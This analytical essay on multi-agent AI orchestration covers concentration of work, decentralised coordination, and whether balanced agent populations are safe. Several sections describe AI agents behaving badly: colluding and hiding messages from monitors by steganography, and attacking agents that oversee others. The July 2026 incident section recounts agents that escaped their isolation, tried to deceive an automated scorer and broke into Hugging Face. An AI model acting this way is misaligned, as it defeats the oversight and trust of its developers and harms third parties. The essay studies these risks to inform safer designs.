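An orchestrator can concentrate the work in a few agents even if it works perfectly and nobody has taken control of it. For *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a "puppeteer" directs a pool of agents. Each agent combines a language model, a way of reasoning (such as planning or criticising) and a set of tools. At each step, the puppeteer reads the current state of the task and chooses which agent acts next.

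The puppeteer learns by REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning. It completes a number of tasks, scores each attempt, and changes its parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid S_t)\right) R_n$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid S_t)$ is the probability of selecting agent $a_t$ in state $S_t$, and $R_n$ is the total reward for attempt $n$. The selections made in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The reward combines the quality of the result, $r$, with the cost of computation:

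$$R_t = \begin{cases} r - \lambda C_t & \text{at the last step} \\ \gamma R_{t+1} - \lambda C_t & \text{before that} \end{cases} \qquad C_t = F\log\left(1 + \frac{t}{\varphi}\right)$$

$F$ measures the computation used, $\varphi$ is the maximum number of steps, $\lambda = 0.1$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\gamma = 0.99$ slightly discounts later rewards. With a limit of four steps, the penalty for the same computation is about three times as large in the last step as in the first, which encourages the puppeteer to finish early.

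Dang and colleagues tested pools of large and small models on four benchmarks covering arithmetic, general knowledge, software development and writing. The table gives the average scores.

| Pool of agents | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, mixed | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Large models, all the same | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Small models, mixed | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| Small models, all the same | 50.7% | 61.5% |

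Training usually helped, and token use fell in almost all settings. But the mixed pool of small models hardly improved. Its score rose on two benchmarks but fell from 56.0% to 54.0% in arithmetic and from 66.5% to 62.7% in software development.

The pattern of interaction also changed. Early on, the puppeteer tried several separate chains of agents. Later, communication became concentrated among a few "hub" agents that it selected repeatedly, and results more often went back to an agent that had already worked on them. The effect was strongest with large models, where the puppeteer sent most decisions through a small group of strong agents. Dang and colleagues measured how densely the agents were connected and how often work moved in cycles, but not how large a share any hub agent held.

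The objective explains why this happens. Suppose agent A solves 80% of tasks at a cost of 0.10 and agent B solves 78% at a cost of 0.05. Their net scores are 0.70 and 0.73. If the orchestrator sends a fraction $p$ of the tasks to B, its average score is

$$0.70 + 0.03\,p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. B should get everything, although it is slightly less capable and its advantage is small. An orchestrator that takes the task into account would still send A the kinds of task at which A does better, so specialists can survive where generalists cannot.

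The entropy term from *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* would soften this. With $\eta = 0.1$, B would get about 57% of the tasks and A 43%, and the average score would drop from 0.73 to about 0.717, so spreading the work lowers the score only slightly when the agents are similar. How many agents keep working also depends partly on the weight the designer gives to cost. According to Dang and colleagues, a puppeteer with no cost term turns into an ordinary large collaboration of agents, possibly with better results.

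In this system only the puppeteer learns, while the agents stay the same. If the agents also learned from their work, the hubs would learn the most and then get even more work. An agent without work produces no evidence that it has improved. An orchestrator could assign some tasks at random to get that evidence, but this is slow. Out of 1,000 tasks, a 5% reserve gives each of five agents ten tasks, and a success rate based on ten tasks has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

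### Orchestrators that evolve

*Trinity* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinator trained with an evolutionary method. The coordinator is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, fewer than 20,000 of which change in training. It directs seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. At each of up to five turns, it selects a model and assigns it a role. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier checks the answer and can end the process by accepting it.

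Training creates about 32 variants of the coordinator through small random changes. It tries each variant on 16 tasks, then combines the variants into the next version, giving more weight to the successful ones. One generation therefore takes about 512 runs. The smallest open model in the pool has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the coordinator, so a component can direct a group of much more capable members.

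The trained coordinator averaged 70.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 66.0% for GPT-5, the best single model when one model filled every role. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the coordinator eventually stopped selecting the four open models and used only the three commercial ones. When Xu and colleagues trained it in other ways, it divided the work very differently.

| Training method | Models selected | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 |
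|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | All about equally often | 25.3% | 45.9% |
| Random search | Often a single one | 37.4% | 79.4% |
| Evolutionary method | Mostly the stronger ones | 61.5% | 88.0% |

All three methods optimized the same objective, so the objective alone does not determine how concentrated the work becomes. REINFORCE divided the work evenly because the coordinator had barely learned anything, so its low scores do not show how much deliberately balancing the work would lower performance.

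Some recent orchestrators can also intervene while a team is working. *EvoSteer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy that can add agents, make an agent repeat its work, remove an agent from the team, and decide when to stop.

EvoSteer demands stronger evidence before it permanently adopts a skill, meaning a written procedure that agents can use. The system runs the same tasks with and without the new skill and counts how often each version wins. If the skill made no difference, the chance of at least $W$ wins in $D$ decisive comparisons would be

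$$p_+ = P\left(\text{Bin}(D, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge W\right)$$

If wins and losses were equally likely, the probability of at least nine wins in ten would be 1.1%. The system tests many skills many times, so it divides a fixed allowance for error among all the tests. With a total allowance of 5%, the first test of the first skill would require a probability below about 0.6%, so nine wins out of ten would fail and ten would pass. Removing an agent requires no such test, although the removal lasts only for that task. To limit an orchestrator's discretion, a designer could require similar evidence before the orchestrator excludes an agent for more than one task.

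### The case for central coordination

Central coordination is harder to reject because it doesn't make teams work worse. Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of team with a single agent, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same. The table shows average success rates on five of their six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Team without one |
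|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Neither kind of team is better overall. Teams with an orchestrator did slightly better in financial analysis and software repair, and teams whose agents communicated directly did better on the other three tasks. The type of task mattered far more than the kind of team. Financial analysis divides naturally into parts that agents can do at the same time, but each planning step in the game depends on the one before.

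Kim and colleagues report a larger difference in how errors spread. Their error factor is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, 7.8 for teams that communicate directly and 17.2 for agents that work separately and have their outputs joined. The factor estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures, so 17.2 does not mean that separate agents give 17 times as many wrong answers. Measured by the share of tasks that fail, the factors are only about 1.1 to 1.3. The error factor also had no significant relationship with performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams.

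A simple model shows how a central check could help. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) assumes that $n$ agents work on separate parts of a task, that each makes an error with probability $p$ independently of the others, and that one uncorrected error spoils the result. If a hub catches each error with probability $d$, the chance of failure is

$$1 - \left[1 - p(1-d)\right]^n$$

With four agents and an error rate of 10%, the task fails 34% of the time without a check and about 10% of the time if the hub catches three quarters of the errors. If the hub itself ruined more than about 27% of the results it handled, the team would do better without it. Errors may also not be independent, since a hub that uses the same model as the agents may share their blind spots and miss the errors that several of them make.

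In this model, a team of four agents can fail at most four times as often as a single agent. The model therefore rules out a factor of 17.2 for failures of this kind, so the paper's comparison with Kim and colleagues' figures does not confirm it.

More direct evidence comes from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), which either changed an agent's instructions so that it made mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. Accuracy fell by 5.5% in teams with a higher-level agent, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in teams where each agent passed its work to the next. The paper attributes the difference to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. This protection requires the higher-level agent to work properly. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the figures may differ for current models.

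Central coordination also makes it easier for people to intervene. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping one agent is not enough if it has already passed parts of its task to others, so overseers have to track every part. An orchestrator that made the assignments has a record of them, whereas agents that pass tasks among themselves may not have a complete one. The controllers with the best results so far, in adversarial networks and bioreactors, were also single controllers with a view of the whole system.

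### Working without a centre

Agents can share measurements without a central monitor. In a simple form of neighbour-to-neighbour consensus, the agents form a ring, and each repeatedly replaces its estimate with the average of its own and its two neighbours' estimates:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{x_{i-1}(t) + x_i(t) + x_{i+1}(t)}{3}$$

Suppose one of five agents scores 90 on a common test and the other four score 40 each, so the average is 50. After four rounds, every agent's estimate of the average is between 48 and 52. Each agent can then compare its own score with the average and slow down if it is too far ahead.

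Larger groups take much longer. Reducing the disagreement by 90% takes about four rounds in a ring of five agents but about 440 in a ring of 50. More connections would speed this up but would require more messages. If a fault makes one agent report the same number forever, all the other estimates drift towards it. Consensus also replaces only the measurement, since an agent that learns it is ahead still has to agree to slow down.

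*AgentNet* (2025) divides work among agents without an orchestrator. Each agent decides whether to do a task itself, split it or forward it to another agent, using its memory of similar tasks. The connections between agents change with experience, which lets agents specialise. But if every agent sends its difficult tasks to the agent that did best last time, that agent can come to dominate without anyone planning it. Without an orchestrator, there may also be nobody who can see how much of the work each agent does.

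*EvoGit* (2025) coordinates coding agents through a shared version graph, which records every version of a program and the versions it came from. An agent takes an existing version, edits it or merges it with another, and adds the result to the graph. The agents do not exchange messages. Old versions remain in the graph, so a bad edit cannot destroy good work. The drawbacks are duplicated effort and a growing number of versions to choose from. A human user periodically reviews the graph and decides which branches to continue, so control is still partly centralized.

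Neither system tries to keep the agents' shares within limits. Direct communication can also become very slow in large groups. Dang and colleagues mention networks of 50 agents that took up to 10 hours to write a few hundred lines of code.

### Dividing the controller's powers

A less drastic alternative is to keep central control but divide it. One body could measure the agents and another could enforce the limits, much like the separation of powers that *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes. Suppose each body independently has a 5% chance of capture in a given year. If abuse requires capturing both, its probability falls from 5% to 0.25%. However, dividing control also makes balancing less reliable. If each body is out of service 1% of the time and balancing needs both, balancing stops almost 2% of the time.

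This calculation assumes that the enforcer checks the monitor's readings. If it acts on every reading automatically, a captured monitor can make it slow any agent, and separating the two roles achieves little. The enforcer therefore needs either the test results or a second monitor's readings to check against.

Outside auditors can examine both bodies. Tomašev and colleagues recommend several independent overseers with the authority to investigate and intervene. They also discuss "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check compliance with public safety goals. Competition could lower the cost of audits, but an orchestrator's operator that selects and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. A public body could avoid this by assigning the auditors, although it would then hold some of the power that the arrangement was meant to spread.

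Audits also take time and data. If an orchestrator's tests overstate the success rate of its owner's agent by 3 percentage points, an auditor who knows the true rate needs about 1,100 test results to detect the bias at two standard errors. While those results accumulate, the favoured agent may gain work and experience that a later correction does not undo.

A third option is to have several controllers vote on each decision. With three controllers and a reliable device to count the votes, two working controllers can outvote a faulty one, but the counting device is then a single point of control. If the controllers must instead agree by exchanging messages, they need a fourth controller to tolerate one arbitrary failure, such as a controller that sends conflicting answers to the others. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) established this kind of limit.

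One way to see why is to count the replies. Let there be $n$ controllers, of which up to $f$ may fail. A failed controller may never answer, so the group must be able to decide after $n - f$ replies. Any two sets of $n - f$ controllers have at least $n - 2f$ members in common. To prevent two conflicting decisions, at least one of these common members must be working properly, which requires

$$n - 2f > f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 3f + 1$$

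Tolerating one faulty controller takes four controllers. If three of the four must approve each decision, any two decisions share at least two approvers, and at least one of those works. With only three controllers, two decisions may have only the faulty controller in common. Tolerating two failures takes seven controllers. If each controller sends one message to every other, a round of voting takes 12 messages with four controllers and 42 with seven.

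Voting works best against independent failures. If each of four controllers fails 5% of the time independently, two or more fail together only 1.4% of the time. If all four use the same model and it has a flaw, they may all fail at once, and the risk stays close to 5%. They can also agree on a bad decision if they all rely on the same misleading test. Using models and tests from different developers would reduce these risks, but the controllers would disagree more often even when all were working properly.

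## Whether a balanced population is a safe one

Five agents could each do a fifth of the work and all give dangerous advice. Balance makes a population safer only if it helps the other agents or the people in charge notice and stop harm.

### The case for mutual checks

If several agents have similar abilities, each can check the others' work, and none can impose its aims on the rest. People can also correct mistakes more easily. If an operator finds a fault in one of five agents that share the work equally, the other four can take over its tasks, whereas an agent doing 90% of the work may be too disruptive to switch off.

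Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems far more capable than themselves, even if no single system was trustworthy. Several different systems would propose answers, and others would check them for mistakes or deception.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* applies the argument to large projects. AI models compete to propose plans, and people choose a plan with advice from other systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while other systems monitor budgets, deadlines and legal compliance and report to people. A system that is superhuman at one of these jobs needs no authority over the others.

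This proposal requires critics that can find the flaws in a plan. The systems can improve at different speeds, but a planner that gets far ahead of every critic could undermine the proposal. How large a lead is too large depends on the task. A critic that could never have found a mathematical proof may still be able to check each step, but judging a twenty-year economic plan may take nearly as much skill as writing one.

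Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar idea to the people and countries that control AI. It recommends spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

### Whether rivals would collude

Mutual checks fail if the agents hide one another's faults. Drexler lists conditions that make this kind of collusion easier or harder.

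| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| A plan that works even if some agents refuse | A plan that fails unless every agent takes part |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | A few controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that other agents can observe | Single decisions that are hard to observe |
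| Shared knowledge of these conditions | No such shared knowledge |

He argues that designers have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right anyway, because competing proposals and varied critics also improve the answers. He also expects designers to use fixed models that treat each problem separately, which leaves the systems no history on which to build cooperation. This reason does not apply to evolving agents that keep memories and learn from one another.

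Suppose a deception works only if 20 agents all stay silent, and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the deception survives about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). If they are copies that always reach the same decision, it survives 90% of the time, and adding more copies would not lower that figure as adding independent agents would.

An agent's incentive to stay silent depends on what it expects the others to do. Let $G$ be its gain if the deception succeeds, $R$ its reward for exposing it, and $q$ the probability that all the others stay silent. If a silent agent gets nothing when someone else exposes the deception, silence pays when

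$$qG > R$$

If 19 other agents each stay silent 95% of the time, $q$ is about 0.38, so $G$ must be more than 2.65 times $R$. If they each stay silent 99% of the time, $q$ is about 0.83, and $G$ only has to be more than 1.21 times $R$.

Much of the disagreement about Drexler's argument is over the value of $q$. Critics expect very capable agents to predict one another well enough that each can stay silent on condition that the others do, which would bring $q$ close to 1. Drexler would keep $q$ low by making the systems different and limiting what they know about each other. A designer could also increase the reward for exposing a deception, but this would not work on an agent that is pursuing something other than the reward.

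Different aims do not rule out collusion either. Suppose two agents each want sole control of a data centre, which each values at 1. People will keep control unless the agents cooperate. If the agents seize it together and toss a coin to decide which of them gets it, each can expect 0.5 instead of nothing. An agent would refuse only if it disliked the other agent winning at least as much as it liked winning.

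Agents with opposed aims may also fight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists conflict and miscoordination, along with collusion, as ways groups of agents fail. One of its case studies concerns unprompted attacks on agents that oversee others. Making agents rivals may therefore encourage them to sabotage as well as scrutinize each other.

Controlled channels are hard to guarantee because agents can hide messages in ordinary text, a technique called steganography. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing collusion among cooperating agents, cites work on this problem.

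### Failures that agents share

Agents that are not colluding can still miss the same fault. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults, and a fraction $c$ of all faults are of a kind that every checker misses. If the checkers' other misses are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them miss a fault is

$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{0.1-c}{1-c}\right)^n$$

| Number of checkers | Chance that all miss, no shared blind spots | Chance that all miss, $c = 5\%$ |
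|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

When half of each checker's misses are shared, a second checker nearly halves the risk, but more checkers add almost nothing.

Some ways of balancing agents give them the same blind spots. Copying the leader, or giving every agent the same lessons, narrows the gap in ability but also makes the agents more alike. Methods that favour unusual agents, such as fitness sharing or the novelty score in *Group-Evolving Agents*, work better when agents have to check each other. Two agents that solve different tasks may still overlook the same faults.

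### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

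No single agent led the attack. The best-known organiser sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, when the attack began in earnest. Its influence was wider than its share of assignments, because other agents passed on parts of the work it gave them. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to it. But it was mostly organising other projects, and METR identified eleven agents as the attack's most important coordinators. A different agent found the first way in, and hundreds of others then switched to the attack.

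Balancing the agents' speeds would probably have changed little. About 95% of the agents were instances of one research model and the rest of GPT-5.6 Sol, so most had the same underlying ability. A cap of 20% on any agent's share of assignments would hardly have affected the main organiser. If all 700 attackers had contributed equally, the index $H$ would have been about 0.0014, which looks like nearly perfect balance.

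Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, including all eleven coordinators, and activity fell sharply. METR does not know why they stopped. Because so many other agents stopped at the same time, the fall does not show how much the attack depended on its coordinators.

The incident met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. The agents were alike, could communicate freely and could see one another's messages. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but the others could continue without it. The attack shows that large numbers offer little protection when the agents are similar, and that agents may get around the isolation their operator relies on. It does not refute Drexler's proposal for diverse systems with controlled channels,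 because these agents were alike and communicated freely.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only the others. Market rules that assume each agent maximises its own reward could fail in such a group, because penalising an agent may not deter it from helping the rest.

Mutual checks between agents also depend on someone acting on what they reveal. In June, agents gained unauthorised access and exchanged messages. An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to investigate. It paused several evaluations, dealt with the weakness behind the unauthorised access, moved to a fresh installation of the affected software, and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours of the first new runs in METR's data.

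The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate such incidents and assess whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation could make later systems safer, but it would be too slow to stop a three-day attack.

AI checkers can adopt the point of view of the agents they check, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's investigation. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on the model, one of the two involved, to read most of the transcripts. METR says that people alone could not have covered so much material in that time. One AI analyst described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first may have made the act sound too concerning, because the other agents had approved it.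 METR did not catch the analysts lying but could not rule it out.

### How agents drift as they evolve

An agent can also become less safe through its own learning, without contact with other agents. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents refused to write harmful code before and after their memory or workflow evolved. They then tried simple fixes.

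| What evolved | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals after a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, over three rounds of software repair | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimisation | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory fix was an instruction to the agent to treat past experience as a reference, not a rule. The evolved workflow produced three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but the combining step favored detailed answers, including harmful ones. Adding an instruction to consider safety at that step recovered only part of the loss.

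Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues tested two of these models every ten steps for 200 steps and found that their safety declined gradually. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its starting level.

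A change in memory can have a more sudden effect. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. Each score was based on only ten test questions, so the experiment illustrates that an agent can change abruptly but does not measure how often this happens.

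In a larger test, Shao and colleagues gave seven models hand-written memories in 40 situations from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or others in 71.8% of cases, and never did so without the memories. Because the memories were written for the test, the result shows how much harm such memories can do, but not how often agents would acquire them. In 25 tests of tools that agents made for themselves, the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 65.5%. This shows a weakness, but there was no earlier measurement to show whether the agents had become less safe.

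Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, studied groups of agents that learn only from their own output. In their mathematical model, $\pi^*$ is the mixture of responses that would best fit human values, and $P_t$ is the group's mixture in round $t$. They measure the loss of safety as the divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z)\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

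where $z$ is a possible response. In each round, the agents produce $N$ examples and all train on them. A type of response with probability $p$ is missing from the examples with probability

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-Np}$$

If one response in 1,000 refuses some rare but dangerous request, a set of 1,000 examples will contain no such refusal about 37% of the time. If training makes the refusal rarer, say one in 10,000, a set of the same size will contain none about 90% of the time, so the agents have fewer and fewer chances to relearn it.

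Wang and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable, but without further assumptions they prove only that a group cut off from outside information cannot gain information about $\pi^*$. To show that safety declines, they have to assume that the group has already neglected some safe responses and that these become less likely when examples of them are missing. The model does not cover groups that receive corrections from users or developers.

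Two systems based on the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters also ran for 20 rounds. In one, a setter and a solver trained on each other's output. Its answers to harmful requests that had been modified to get past its safeguards became more harmful, rising from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the other, agents accumulated memories of their conversations. Its resistance to such requests fell more slowly than the first system's, but its accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell faster. The first system was already unsafe under attack at the start, with a score of 3.6, so the experiment shows a further decline in safeguards that were already weak.

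Examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues describe agents that praised a call for AI autonomy or adopted an invented religion. These are selected conversations without a comparison group, so they cannot show how common such behaviour is or whether the agents had changed.

### Why equal speeds do not prevent drift

In Wang and colleagues' model, all agents update at the same rate, once a round on the same examples, yet safety can still decline. Suppose two agents each give safe answers 99% of the time, and each update reduces that share by 1% of its current value. After 100 updates, both answer safely about 36% of the time. The gap between them stays at zero, so a controller that measures only the gap would not intervene.

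Slowing both agents would postpone the decline and allow more testing, but each update would do as much damage as before. To prevent drift, the controller has to measure safety itself and reject updates that reduce it. Wang and colleagues suggest using an outside verifier, regularly comparing the agents with the original model and restoring an earlier version if they change too much, but they report no tests of these measures.

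A difference in how fast agents evolve can be useful. An agent that never updates keeps its original behaviour and can serve as a reference for judging the others. If a balancing rule makes it learn from the faster agents, the population loses that reference. But an agent that never updates may eventually be unable to understand what the others are doing.

### The cost of holding back a better agent

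Balance can also take work away from the safest agent. Suppose agent A makes a harmful error in 1% of its tasks and the other agents make one in 3% of theirs. If A does 60% of 10,000 tasks, the population makes 180 harmful errors. Capping A's share at 40% raises the total to 220.

The cap limits the damage if A has a hidden flaw that ruins all its work, because 4,000 tasks are then lost instead of 6,000. If such a flaw has a probability of 1%, the cap saves 20 tasks on average but causes 40 extra errors. Counting a ruined task as one error, the cap is worthwhile only if losing 60% of the work at once is much worse than losing 40%. This might be the case, for example, if the other agents could take over 4,000 tasks but not 6,000, or if a 60% share of the work let A decide every vote.

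A supporter of the cap could reply that A's low error rate describes only its past. The customer-service agent also had a steady record until one refund changed its behaviour. Helping the other agents improve would avoid restraining A, but it would make those agents more capable even though they make three times as many harmful errors.

Drexler's division of jobs suggests limiting A's authority but not its ability. A could propose plans for every task while other systems criticise them and people decide. Drexler also argues that better-aligned AI is more useful and that safety will depend on useful AI. These claims are a reason not to slow a well-behaved leader.

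The same tension appears in Forethought's advice on who should control AI, which recommends both spreading access and making it more likely that the most powerful decision-makers are responsible, competent and accountable. If the most responsible developer is also in the lead, giving rivals equal access may shift power to less careful developers. But backing the leader works only if it has been judged correctly and stays responsible once it has no strong rivals.

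Slowing progress at every AI company would give evaluators more time to find problems, just as slowing a population of agents would let testing keep up. It would not necessarily bring the companies closer to balance. If a leader and a follower both halve their speed, the leader stays ahead and the gap keeps growing, at half the previous rate. Companies and AI agents also differ in how their agreements could be enforced. Companies can make agreements through people whom courts and regulators can hold responsible, while an agreement between AI agents would need some other means of enforcement.
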